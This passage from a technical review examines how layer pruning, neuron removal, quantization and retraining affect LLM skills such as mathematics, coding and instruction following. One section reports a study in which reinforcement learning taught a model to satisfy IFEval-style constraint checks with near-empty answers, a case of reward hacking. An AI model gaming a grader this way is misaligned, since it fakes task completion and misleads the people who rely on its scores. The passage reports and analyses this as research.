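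A layer that turns a vector only slightly can still matter. If the vector has length 10 and the layer adds a correction of length 1 at a right angle to it, the layer's score is only about 0.005, but that correction might determine which digit the model writes next.

The ranking can also depend on the sample text. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, found that the first layers removed from Qwen3-8B were 20, 17 and 21 when they ranked the layers using books, but 2, 3 and 1 when they used MATH-500 problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first ten layers removed were between 19 and 29 whichever sample text they used. Those ten don't include layers 15 and 18, which Nepal and colleagues found critical to Llama's mathematical ability, so deleting those two layers probably doesn't explain Llama's losses under this rule.

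An even simpler rule, reverse order, removes layers from the end of the network but keeps the final one. Gromov and colleagues found that this did much more damage at first than a similarity rule, but that recovery training brought the two rules' MMLU and BoolQ scores close together. They concluded that the training repaired the mismatch where they had cut the network and did not add knowledge. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) also reports similar results from two selection rules after retraining with 25% of layers removed, but a clear difference at 50%.

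### Retraining on the intact model's answers

Shrestha and colleagues tested how much retraining on a single graphics processor could restore. They removed about a quarter of the layers from four instruct models, then retrained the models with QLoRA, which stores each original weight in 4 bits and trains a small set of added weights.

Their main method trains the pruned model on self-generated responses. The intact model answers the prompts in an instruction dataset, and these answers replace the dataset's own. This is a simple form of distillation with the intact model as teacher. The pruned model doesn't have to learn another writer's style while it recovers from the damage.

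The score after retraining depended heavily on which answers the model was trained on. Shrestha and colleagues used Block Influence to choose eight layers to remove from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained the pruned model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the guessing rate. When they instead trained it on the same prompts with the intact model's answers, it scored 65.7%, close to the intact model's score of about 68%. So a low score after recovery training doesn't prove that pruning removed the knowledge.

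The next table shows the same pruned Llama model after training on Dolci, a broader dataset of about 90,000 examples. Each figure is a percentage of the intact model's score.

| Test | Dataset's answers | Intact model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Seven classification tests (average) | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| GSM8K | 46.9 | 75.8 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 44.4 | 63.4 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 30.8 | 39.0 |
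| XSum (news summaries) | 6.8 | 75.4 |
| Four generative tests (average) | 32.2 | 63.4 |

Even with the better answers, Llama kept about 90% of its classification scores but only 63.4% of its generative scores. More than half of the improvement in the generative average came from summaries, so the average is a poor measure of how much reasoning the method restored.

These percentages exaggerate the gap because guessing alone would score 25% or 50% on the classification tests. Subtracting the guessing rate from both scores lowers Llama's 90% to about 84% if the scores are averaged first, or 76% if the seven ratios are averaged. Some gap remains after this correction.

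In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, whether mathematics was harder to restore than knowledge depended on which layers were removed. After pruning by Block Influence and the same recovery training, the model reached 31% of its original margin above chance on MMLU, which tests knowledge, and 33% of its original score on GSM8K, which tests mathematics. When layers were pruned from the end instead, it reached 59% on MMLU and 15% on GSM8K.

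Llama also lost nearly all of its summarization ability when Shrestha and colleagues pruned from the end. With only the last two layers removed, it kept less than 4% of its XSum score after retraining, compared with 98% when they used Block Influence to choose the two layers. The two rules gave similar classification averages when they removed eight layers, so a developer who ran only classification tests would have missed the loss in summarization.

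Removing fewer layers does less harm. With two layers chosen by Block Influence removed, Llama kept 93% of its GSM8K score and 86% of its average score on generative tasks. Removing about 10% of the layers made it 13% faster, and removing about 25% made it 30% faster.

### Training on the tested skill

Shrestha and colleagues removed eight layers each from Llama and Mistral, and seven from Qwen. Because general instruction data might contain too little mathematics to restore a GSM8K score, they had each intact model write eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem, then trained all the weights of its pruned version on nearly 54,000 of those solutions.

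| Model | Intact | Pruned | Retrained | Share of intact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% | 65% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 46.1% | not listed | 11.3% | 25% |

For Qwen, they used GSM8K itself to choose the layers, repeatedly removing the layer whose removal lowered the score least. Even with this favourable setup, Qwen scored 24 points below the intact model.

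But retraining can achieve more than this. Llama reached 60.1% and Mistral 18.2% after training on the intact models' answers to Dolci prompts, even though that method trained only LoRA adapters. Dolci's broader material may have repaired general abilities that GSM8K solutions exercise too little.

Reinforcement learning on GSM8K after this recovery training brought a further, limited improvement. It raised Qwen, pruned by Block Influence, from 33% to 42% of its intact score. When Shrestha and colleagues instead chose which layers to remove by their effect on a benchmark, Qwen reached 58% without reinforcement learning, so a better choice of layers helped more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning raised Mistral from about 40% to 61% of its intact score, but the score fell sharply when training continued beyond 1,500 steps.

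Retraining also only partly restored basic arithmetic, which suffers when a single layer is missing. On the single-token test, Llama scored about 60% before pruning and 50% after pruning and retraining. Retrained models still wrote programs with unbalanced brackets and undefined variables. These results don't show how much of the remaining loss comes from faulty arithmetic or syntax and how much from poor planning.

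### Minitron and 94 billion tokens

The Minitron models had a far larger training budget. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) made two smaller models, each with 4.5 billion weights, from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For the first, they removed 16 of the 32 layers, choosing a consecutive block whose removal did the least harm on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. For the second, they kept every layer but made the layers narrower.

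They then trained each pruned model for 94 billion tokens to match the intact model's next-token probabilities. Before this, they had further trained the intact model on about 100 billion tokens of the same kind of data, because they had no access to its original training data and using the unadapted model as the target gave worse results. Afterward, they fine-tuned the pruned models on mathematics, code and instructions, and trained them on preferences.

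| Model and test | Intact | Narrower | Half the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, MMLU | 65.3% | 60.5% | 58.7% |
| Base, GSM8K | 48.6% | 41.2% | 16.8% |
| Instruct, MMLU | 69.4% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Instruct, GSM8K | 83.8% | 79.8% | 71.1% |

Before instruction fine-tuning, the model with half its layers removed scored 90% as high as the intact model on MMLU but only 35% as high on GSM8K. After instruction fine-tuning, it reached 71.1% on GSM8K, which is 85% of the intact instruct model's score.

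Shrestha and colleagues had much less success with the public version of this shallow model, which had been distilled but hadn't gone through the later stages. After they trained it on self-generated responses to Dolci prompts, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K. They report this as 49.2% of the intact score, which is consistent with dividing by the base model's 48.6%. It is only 30% of the 79.3% they measured for the intact instruct model.

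They treat the case as suggestive because Minitron differs from their experiments in the number of layers removed, how those layers were chosen, the training data and the later training. They also acknowledge that Sreenivas and colleagues achieved better scores with several more stages of fine-tuning. The measured recovery depends strongly on what follows distillation, as the difference between 23.9% and 71.1% shows.

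### Long reasoning with one to three layers missing

Some models improve when they can write more before answering, an effect called test-time scaling. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning (sequential scaling) or make several separate attempts (parallel scaling). Wang and colleagues tested whether these benefits survive pruning in Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 long solutions.

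They tested the models on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They either removed layers, chosen by Block Influence or taken from the end of the model, or merged neighbouring layers into one. They allowed the models between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning.

Qwen3-8B largely kept its ability to benefit from longer reasoning after one layer was removed, but lost most of it after two or three were removed. With 8,192 tokens, its average AIME score over the three methods was 44.8% with one layer removed and 14.8% with two. Removing even one layer seriously damaged s1.1-7B. More attempts still helped the pruned Qwen model, but did not bring it level with the intact model once two layers were removed.

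The damaged models often repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. Removing one layer, chosen by Block Influence, from s1.1-7B raised the share of looping answers from 30% to 83%. Penalizing repeated tokens during sampling lowered the scores further.

Wang and colleagues tried to repair the models by training them with LoRA on 1,000 examples and by training all the weights on 1,000 or 10,000 examples. Training all the weights on 10,000 examples worked best but still left most models well below their intact scores. For s1.1-7B, the 1,000 examples were the same ones that had given the intact network its long reasoning, but they were no longer enough once a layer was missing. A small dataset can therefore bring out a skill in one network and fail to do so in another that lacks some of the pre-trained parts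 the skill uses.

When one layer chosen by Block Influence was removed from s1.1-7B, the average number of times the model checked its work in an AIME solution fell from 2.2 to 0.9. Retraining raised the average to 2.3 and eliminated loops, but accuracy did not recover as fully. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining hid the damage without repairing it.

The failure wasn't uniform, however. When they removed two late layers from Qwen3-8B and trained it with LoRA on 1,000 examples, it scored 93.4% on MATH-500, so it lost at most 6.6 points there. That score may be slightly inflated, because they used the test itself to choose the best of five learning rates.

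### Distillation with half a billion tokens

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that large-scale retraining might restore long reasoning, but thought it would probably require the original pre-training data. In *E³-Pruner*, Yuan, Bai and colleagues (2025) soon achieved much better recovery without that data. They removed a quarter of the layers from Qwen3-32B and used 0.5 billion tokens, mostly for recovery training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The smaller dataset that Wang and colleagues used contained about 4.7 million tokens, less than a hundredth as many.

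Yuan and colleagues gradually removed layers during training while learning which ones to keep. They then trained the pruned model to match the intact model's probabilities over its most likely next tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i \sum_{c} p_i(c)\log\frac{p_i(c)}{q_i(c)}$$

At position *i*, *p*ᵢ(*c*) is the intact model's probability for token *c*, and *q*ᵢ(*c*) is the pruned model's. The inner sum measures how much these probabilities differ. *H*ᵢ is the intact model's uncertainty, so the loss gives more weight to positions where several continuations are plausible. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the pruned model one correct token at each position, while this method also gives it the probabilities of the alternatives.

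The table compares this method with a simpler one that chose layers by Block Influence and then distilled the model with the same number of tokens.

| Test | Intact Qwen3-32B | E³-Pruner | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 79.6% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 71.3% | 64.2% | 61.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.9% | 60.3% | 57.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 76.5% | 70.1% | 70.5% |

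The MATH-500 score was so close to the maximum that it could hide a loss on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the model lost about 8 points. It kept roughly 90% of its score on both AIME tests and in programming, and 92% on MMLU-Pro, so mathematics did not appear to recover much less than knowledge.

Distillation probably accounts for much of the recovery, since the simple Block Influence rule came close. The choice of layers still mattered, because a third method with the same training budget reached only 58.8% on AIME 2024. Yuan and colleagues achieved better recovery than Wang and colleagues, but they also used a larger model, more data and a different kind of training, so the comparison does not show what caused the difference.

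Even with their method, heavy pruning can also sharply reduce performance on the kind of test that first made pruning look harmless. When they removed half the layers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and retrained it on web text, its MMLU score fell from 79.8% to 36.5%.

### Too few layers or too little training?

A pruned model may stay below its old score after retraining because it no longer has enough layers. Layers run in sequence, so their number limits how many dependent operations the model can carry out before it writes the next token. Suppose a calculation takes 30 operations, each of which needs the previous result, and each layer can do one. A model with 32 layers can finish it in one pass, but a model with 24 cannot, however much it is trained. The 24-layer model could still write down an intermediate result and continue from there, but this takes more tokens and gives it more chances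 to make a mistake.

Alternatively, the remaining layers may be able to restore the lost performance but have had too little training to do so. Minitron strongly supports this explanation for Llama's incomplete recovery on GSM8K. Its 16-layer model reached 71.1%, while the 24-layer Llama that Shrestha and colleagues retrained on GSM8K reached only 51.5%. Both models' layers have the same width, and a 24-layer network can imitate a 16-layer one if its eight extra layers pass their input on unchanged. A lack of layers therefore cannot explain the 24-layer model's lower score.

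Depth may still make skills easier to learn or more reliable. After the same amount of distillation, the narrower Minitron model did much better on GSM8K than the shallower one, and it still led by almost 9 points after instruction fine-tuning. An earlier Minitron paper, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), recommends removing width instead of depth in models of up to 15 billion weights.

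Recovery can also be incomplete when every layer remains. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) describes an experiment from *ReCal* (2026) in which removing neurons from Qwen3-8B lowered its average AIME score from 61.4% to 2.2%. Distillation raised it back to 41.7%. With a better choice of neurons to remove, the same kind of training brought the score to 48.5%, so incomplete recovery can be partly due to removing the wrong neurons.

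By contrast, *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B still scored 96.2% on MATH-500 after losing 40% of its individual weights, without any retraining. This method removes some connections but keeps every layer and neuron, so the share of weights removed does not reliably predict how much performance a model loses.

A larger training budget can separate the two explanations only if researchers track the score during training. If the score levels off well below that of the intact model despite more and better data, the network may be too shallow. If it keeps rising, the earlier budget was too small. Shrestha and colleagues therefore say that their experiments do not rule out recovery. Even if the skill returned after billions of tokens, the model might have relearned it rather than retained it through pruning.

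### Whose skill was lost?

Most of these studies pruned only post-trained models. Shrestha and colleagues tested instruct models, and Wang and colleagues tested reasoning models. Their results show how much of a model's ability returns with retraining, but not whether the ability that doesn't return came from pre-training or fine-tuning. Calculating how much of the gain from fine-tuning is retained would also require pruning and retraining the corresponding base models.

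Wang and colleagues could have done something similar by pruning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the same way as s1.1-7B. This would have shown how much of the improvement from those 1,000 long solutions survived. Song and colleagues removed layers from both a base model and its distilled version, but only one layer at a time and without retraining the models afterward.

Minitron comes closest to a comparison with recovery training, but its instruction fine-tuning came after the layers were removed. On GSM8K, the intact instruct model scored 35.2 points above the intact base model. For the model with half the layers, the difference was 54.3 points. These figures show that a shallow network can still learn from fine-tuning, but they don't show that an existing gain can survive the loss of layers. The base models were also tested with five examples in the prompt and the instruct models with none, and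 the two instruct models were trained differently.

Retraining a pruned base model on the intact instruct model's answers would itself be instruction fine-tuning, so it would narrow the gap between the pruned base and instruct models even if the instruct model had lost nothing. Training both on the same web text, as Gromov and colleagues did with their models, would avoid this problem, though it might restore less of either model's mathematical ability.

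## Removing neurons or lowering numerical precision

Martra pruned a base model and its instruct version in the same way, a comparison most studies of layer removal don't make. Martra used width pruning, which removes neurons from the MLPs but keeps every layer and all the attention weights. Quantization is usually milder, because it keeps every neuron and only rounds the weights.

### Ranking neurons by their largest weights

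Each neuron in a gated MLP has one set of incoming weights in the gate matrix and another in the up matrix. Martra scores neuron *i* by its peak-to-peak magnitude (PPM):

$$\text{PPM}_i = \Big(\max_j W^{\text{gate}}_{ij} + \big|\min_j W^{\text{gate}}_{ij}\big|\Big) + \Big(\max_j W^{\text{up}}_{ij} + \big|\min_j W^{\text{up}}_{ij}\big|\Big)$$

If a neuron's gate weights run from −0.3 to 0.5 and its up weights from −0.2 to 0.4, its score is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Martra removed the lowest-scoring neurons, taking the same share from every layer, and did not retrain the models.

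The effect of removing neurons depends heavily on the rule used to choose them. Removing 10% of the neurons from the base version of Llama-3.2-1B raised its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 5.4 to 17.9 with one rule and to between 407 and 1,523 with three others. One of those three was the common L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

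The difference may come from neurons with a few very large weights. Suppose one neuron has one weight of 1.0 in a matrix and 2,047 weights of about ±0.01, while another has 2,048 weights of about ±0.05. The first neuron has a larger peak-to-peak magnitude (1.01 versus 0.10) but a smaller L2 norm (1.1 versus 2.3), so the two rules would remove different neurons.

PPM did less harm than three alternatives in Martra's tests. Martra did not try removing neurons at random, so the results do not show that the neurons PPM removes matter less than average.

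### Knowledge falls while IFEval rises

The main experiments used the base versions of Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, at six levels of pruning from 10% to 60%. Some of the results were:

| Base model | Neurons removed | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None | 31.1% | 6.6% | 10.4% | 5.8 |
| 1B | 40% | 26.9% | 2.1% | 15.2% | 90 |
| 1B | 60% | 25.5% | 2.1% | 13.7% | 2,941 |
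| 3B | None | 56.1% | 26.8% | 9.4% | 4.0 |
| 3B | 10% | 43.3% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 6.1 |
| 3B | 40% | 25.9% | 1.8% | 16.5% | 51 |
| 3B | 60% | 25.9% | 2.3% | 13.3% | 5,960 |

Martra concludes that knowledge and arithmetic are fragile while instruction following is robust. In this account, neurons with small weights mainly store facts, and neurons with large weights help the model follow instructions. Pruning might improve instruction following by removing spurious patterns memorized in pre-training.

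The 3B model provides good evidence for the part of this conclusion about fragile capabilities, since it lost 13 points on MMLU and nearly half its GSM8K score when only 10% of its neurons were removed. The 1B model provides weaker evidence about arithmetic, as Martra acknowledges, because it could hardly solve GSM8K problems before pruning.

The claim of robustness is doubtful. A perplexity of 2,941 means the model was about as uncertain of a passage's last word as if it were choosing among 2,941 equally likely words. A model that uncertain can hardly write sensible text, yet it scored higher on IFEval than the intact model did.

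The same doubt applies to MUSR, a multiple-choice test of multi-step reasoning. Martra counts performance on it as robust because the 1B model's score rose from 34.0% to 42.9% with 40% of its neurons removed, while the 3B model's stayed near 36%. But GPT-2 XL, a much weaker model from 2019, scores about 37% on MUSR, according to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of test results. The Llama models were probably close to guessing even before pruning, which would leave little reasoning ability for pruning to remove.

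### What IFEval awards to meaningless text

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes IFEval as 541 prompts with one to three constraints each. The grading program checks only those constraints. One prompt, in a copy on Hugging Face, asks for a blog post of 400 or more words about sleeping in a hammock. If the program checks only the length of that post, a response consisting of the word "hammock" written 400 times would pass.

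Weak models can therefore score well above zero. GPT-2 XL, which had no instruction fine-tuning, has a leaderboard score of about 20%, higher than either Llama base model scored at any level of pruning, though the leaderboard's scoring method may be different.

Goldstein and colleagues show that a model can learn to pass such checks without doing the task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on IFTrain, a dataset whose reward depends only on meeting constraints like those in IFEval. The median length of its answers to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. Some answers that earned full reward contained little more than the required symbols. In the first 180 steps, the model's IFEval score rose from 71.2% to 76.4%, while its score on AdvancedIF, which also grades content, fell from 39.2% to 37.4%.

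In Martra's 1B base model, the rise from 10.4% to 15.2% means 26 more prompts out of 541. That is somewhat more than chance would usually produce, but the model may not have understood the instructions any better. Its damaged text might satisfy more constraints simply because it is longer or contains fewer commas. Martra does not give a breakdown by type of constraint, which would help to check this.

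### The pruned base and instruct models converge

Martra also pruned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 40% and 60%. The table gives the four scores at 40% and the retained gain, which is the share of the instruct model's lead over the base model that remains when both are pruned by the same amount.

| Test | Base, intact | Instruct, intact | Base, 40% removed | Instruct, 40% removed | Retained gain at 40% | Retained gain at 60% |
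|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 10.4% | 36.4% | 15.2% | 14.6% | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 33.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| MMLU | 31.1% | 45.6% | 26.9% | 26.1% | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| TruthfulQA-MC2 | 37.7% | 43.8% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 0.11 | −0.36 |

The instruct model's gains on IFEval, GSM8K and MMLU disappeared after pruning. With 40% pruning, it passed three fewer IFEval prompts than the equally pruned base model, and with 60% pruning, the two passed the same number.

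Martra suggests that instruction fine-tuning stores its changes in neurons with a low peak-to-peak magnitude, while the base model's abilities lie in the other neurons. If so, pruning would remove what fine-tuning added and leave the base model's abilities, because the rule removes low-magnitude neurons first.

If that were so, the pruned instruct model should have scored about as well as the intact base model, which got 31.1% on MMLU and 6.6% on GSM8K. The pruned instruct model got 26.1% and 1.7%. Pruning also raised the base model's perplexity on Wikipedia text almost fivefold, from 11.6 to 56.3. A simpler explanation is that pruning damaged both models so badly that they would get similar scores wherever their skills were stored.

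Martra notes that the instruct model's IFEval score did not fall below the base model's at 60%, and takes this as a sign that basic instruction following survived. But a model that writes nonsense still passes some IFEval prompts, so the scores would have stopped falling at about this level anyway.

The explanation also fits poorly with Martra's account, which linked instruction following in the base models to neurons with large weights. For both to be true, fine-tuning would have had to improve instruction following through neurons with small weights. That is possible, but the scores can be explained without it.

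Milder pruning of a larger model would be a better test. Removing just 10% of the neurons from the 1B base model cut its MMLU score to 25.1%, about what guessing would give, so the score had almost no room to fall further at any level tested. The 3B base model still scored 43.3% on MMLU and 14.2% on GSM8K after losing 10% of its neurons. If the 3B instruct version kept its lead over the base model at that point, fine-tuned skills would not be especially fragile. Martra lacked the computing resources to test that version and calls the findings from the one instruct model preliminary.

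The storage claim also needs a test that doesn't remove neurons. Song and colleagues restored the base weights in individual attention matrices of a distilled model, and one could do the same for the low-scoring neurons of an instruct model. If the gain disappeared but the model still wrote normally, fine-tuning's contribution would depend on those neurons. Resetting an equal number of high-scoring neurons to their base weights would show whether it matters which neurons are reset.

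### A truthfulness score that rises with damage

TruthfulQA behaves differently because of how its MC2 score works. Each question comes with several true and false answers, and MC2 is the share of the model's probability that falls on the true ones:

$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{\text{true}} p}{\sum_{\text{true}} p + \sum_{\text{false}} p}$$

Suppose a question lists three true and four false answers, and a base model that has learned a popular misconception puts 30% of its probability on the true ones. If damage makes all seven answers equally likely, the score rises from 30% to 3/7, or about 43%, without any gain in knowledge.

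Martra found signs of this effect. Removing 60% of the neurons raised the 1B base model's MC2 score from 37.7% to 46.6%. MC1, which counts how often the model ranks the single correct answer first, barely changed, from 23.4% to 23.8%. Across the seven 3B models, from intact to 60% pruned, MC2 tended to rise as MMLU fell, with a correlation of −0.86. The correlation was weaker in the 1B models and not statistically significant. Martra concludes that the rise is probably a scoring effect but does not rule out a real improvement.

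The instruct model's MC2 score stayed at about 44% at both levels of pruning, and Martra describes the capability as robust. But the model's lead over the base model shrank from 6.1 points to 0.7 at 40% pruning, and at 60% it trailed by 2.2 points. If pruning was flattening both models' probabilities, the steady score is not evidence that the instruct model retained anything it learned from fine-tuning.

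### Neurons selected by their activity

Another way to choose neurons is to see which ones respond to a task. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, did this with instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, in sizes of 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They recorded how active each neuron was while the model read 800 prompts from its own field, and again while it read "distractor" prompts (questions about a passage, and everyday conversation). The selectivity of neuron *n* is

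$$S_n = \frac{\mu_{\text{target},n} - \mu_{\text{distractor},n}}{\sigma_n + \epsilon}$$

where the two μ are its average activity on each kind of prompt, σ is the spread of its activity over all prompts, and ε only prevents division by zero. Selective pruning removes the neurons with the lowest values and reverse pruning those with the highest.

With reverse pruning, the models nearly failed after losing 5% of their neurons and scored zero after losing about 10%. Selective pruning of 10% lowered the mathematics models' scores by about two points. Random pruning, tried with two different random selections of neurons, always did more harm than selective pruning.

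Siam and colleagues then trained LoRA adapters on the selectively pruned models for two passes over 7,500 GSM8K training problems or 7,000 programming examples. Each cell gives the score before and after this recovery training. The mathematics models are scored on GSM8K and the code models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks.

| Neurons removed | Math 7B | Math 1.5B | Code 7B | Code 1.5B |
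|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 92.2% → 92.6% | 82.1% → 82.2% | 79.3% → 82.3% | 45.1% → 50.6% |
| 20% | 85.7% → 88.3% | 68.9% → 74.4% | 65.9% → 78.1% | 32.9% → 44.5% |
| 35% | 57.9% → 73.8% | 22.4% → 51.3% | 43.3% → 68.3% | 6.7% → 31.1% |

Siam and colleagues conclude that the models are robust until 15% to 20% of neurons are removed, after which accuracy falls faster. The threshold is less clear across the four individual models. The small code model lost 15 points when the first 5% of neurons were removed, while the large mathematics model's steepest fall came between 25% and 30%.

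Many of the damaged models failed to stop writing. With 30% of its neurons removed, the 7B mathematics model looped or failed to end its answer on 99.7% of problems, yet still got 68.7% of them right, because it usually gave the answer before the repetition or excess text began. Stopping the model after its boxed final answer fixes these cases. But looping in the middle of the reasoning, which became more common with heavier pruning, does reduce accuracy.

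With 35% of neurons removed, recovery training restored between 43% and 59% of the lost points. The training data may have limited the small code model's recovery. After training, it scored between 49% and 51% whether it had lost 5%, 10% or 15% of its neurons, well below its original 62.8%. Training the intact model on the same examples would show whether the data alone lowers its score to that level. The mathematics scores may overstate the method's effectiveness, since the adapters learned from GSM8K's training problems.

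Siam and colleagues make a stronger case for specialized neurons than Martra does, because they compared different choices of neurons. Reverse pruning also left the answers to distractor prompts relatively similar to the originals, so it had not simply destroyed the model's ability to write. But they measured activity only while the models read the prompts. A neuron that responds to numerals or to the wording of school problems would get a high score even if it took no part in the calculation. Distractors that contain numbers but require no calculation would help distinguish such neurons from those that do take part.

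The results also don't show when these neurons became essential. Siam and colleagues tested no base models, and Qwen2.5-Math had extra mathematical pre-training before instruction fine-tuning, so the neurons may have become essential during that pre-training.

### How rounding can erase a fine-tuned change

Quantization stores each weight as one of a limited number of values. In its simplest form,

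$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

where the scale *s* is the distance between neighbouring values. Four bits allow 16 different values and three bits only eight, so fewer bits usually mean larger rounding errors.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DAQ* that rounding is especially damaging to the effects of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes weights so little. They tested this on DeepSeek-V3, which they fine-tuned on a small set of dialogues in a distinctive style and then quantized to 8 bits. They graded the answers from 0 to 2, separately for style and for general qualities such as accuracy.

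| Model | Style | General |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, 16 bits | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| Fine-tuned, 16 bits | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| Fine-tuned, 8 bits, one scale per block of weights | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| Fine-tuned, 8 bits, one scale per channel | 1.323 | 1.501 |

They didn't quantize the starting model as well. If its style score had stayed at 0.215 after quantization, the retained gain would be 0.58 with one scale per block and 0.74 with one per channel. General ability did not decline, so in this case the fine-tuned behaviour was more fragile than the abilities the model already had.

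The starting weights probably made the test unusually harsh, though. DeepSeek had released them in 8-bit form, and Yu and colleagues converted them to 16 bits, so they still had values that an 8-bit format can represent. Rounding to similar values would undo small changes to the weights.

In most models, the weights lie between the rounding points, so a small change survives rounding on average. Suppose ten weights run from 5.0 to 5.9 in steps of 0.1. Rounded to whole numbers, five become 5 and five become 6, for a total of 55. If fine-tuning adds 0.3 to each weight, two become 5 and eight become 6, for a total of 58. The total rises by 3, the same amount that fine-tuning added. Each rounded weight moves by either 0 or 1 instead of 0.3, so rounding adds noise, but it does not systematically undo the training.

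The style score also depends on how the rounding scale is chosen. Yu and colleagues first searched for the scale with the smallest average squared rounding error, and the score fell as low as 0.260, close to the starting model's score. Choosing the scale that kept the most weight changes pointing in their original direction gave scores between 1.51 and 1.76 in six settings, around the 16-bit score. An 8-bit model can therefore keep the whole gain if the rounding takes the starting weights into account. These results concern a conversational style from a toy dataset, and a skill such as mathematics might behave differently.

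### Reasoning with fewer bits

Reasoning models tolerate moderate quantization well. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) recommends two settings as lossless: 8-bit weights with 8-bit activations (the numbers that pass through the network), and 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. It also reports larger losses on harder tasks and in models trained by reinforcement learning.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) includes results for one reasoning model that show how much test difficulty matters. GPTQ and AWQ are common methods of quantizing weights.

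| Weights | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | LiveCodeBench | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 91.1% | 93.2% | 45.6% | 37.7% | |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 91.1% | 92.6% | 45.6% | 38.4% | +7% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 90.6% | 93.4% | 43.3% | 36.2% | +3% |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 90.1% | 91.0% | 30.0% | 27.2% | +22% |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 90.4% | 91.2% | 30.0% | 26.9% | +22% |

At 3 bits, the model lost a third of its AIME score but only about a point on GSM8K, so a developer who tested only school mathematics would have missed nearly all the damage. Small differences in these results mean little, because the same model's score on graduate-level science questions rose by eight points with one 4-bit method and fell by 2.5 with the other.

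The longer answers don't seem to help. A penalty on selected tokens shortened the 3-bit GPTQ model's answers by 13% and raised its average score by about two points. The penalty also raised the 16-bit model's score by about three points, so the benefit was not specific to the quantized model. *RATIO* (2026), which summarizes earlier studies, notes that quantization can lengthen the reasoning even when accuracy does not fall.

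These losses were measured in finished reasoning models, so they don't show whether the lost ability came from pre-training or post-training. Most of the layer-pruning results have the same limitation. Quantization is well suited to a comparison with base models because the reasoning model at 3 bits was clearly worse but still scored far above the bottom of the scale, whereas Martra's pruned models had almost nothing left to compare.

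Writing out the reasoning may protect against rounding errors. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) tested models on writing exact commands for other software. Quantization cut the score of Qwen-3 0.6B from 62.3% to 16.8% when the model answered without reasoning first. Models that reasoned first held up better, and the paper suggests that the written steps help correct errors. This seems at odds with the larger losses in models trained by reinforcement learning, but the tasks were very different. A long proof for a competition problem has many more places to go wrong than the few lines of reasoning that may be enough for a short command.

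A fine-tuned skill can also fail when the fine-tuned weights themselves are not rounded. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whose reasoning ability is stored in a separate set of added weights. It reports that these weights, kept at full precision, were "essentially non-functional" when a simple quantization method had reduced the underlying model to 4-bit weights. Training the added weights on top of the quantized model solved the problem. They had presumably learned to work with the original model's internal vectors, which rounding changed. The quantized model's score without the added weights would also be needed to tell how much of the failure came from this mismatch, because the simple method may have badly damaged the model itself.

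## What later training does to fine-tuned skills

Fine-tuning a released model on new material changes its weights without removing any layers or neurons, but the model may still fail at something it could do before. The lost skill is suppressed if a little training restores it, and erased if the model has to learn it from scratch. The model gives wrong answers in both cases, so it is impossible to determine from a test score which has happened.

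### Wrapped abilities in small models

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, looked for the difference inside small models whose abilities they had chosen themselves. In their main experiment, they trained a small transformer to count how often a letter occurs in a string, usually the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions, every training string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could either learn to count *b* or keep counting *a* and add one:

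$$\text{answer}(x) = g(f(x)), \qquad f(x) = \text{number of } a\text{'s in } x, \qquad g(n) = n + 1$$

Here *f* is the old ability and *g* is what Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. A model that has learned the wrapper no longer outputs the number of *a*'s, so it seems to have lost the ability to count them.
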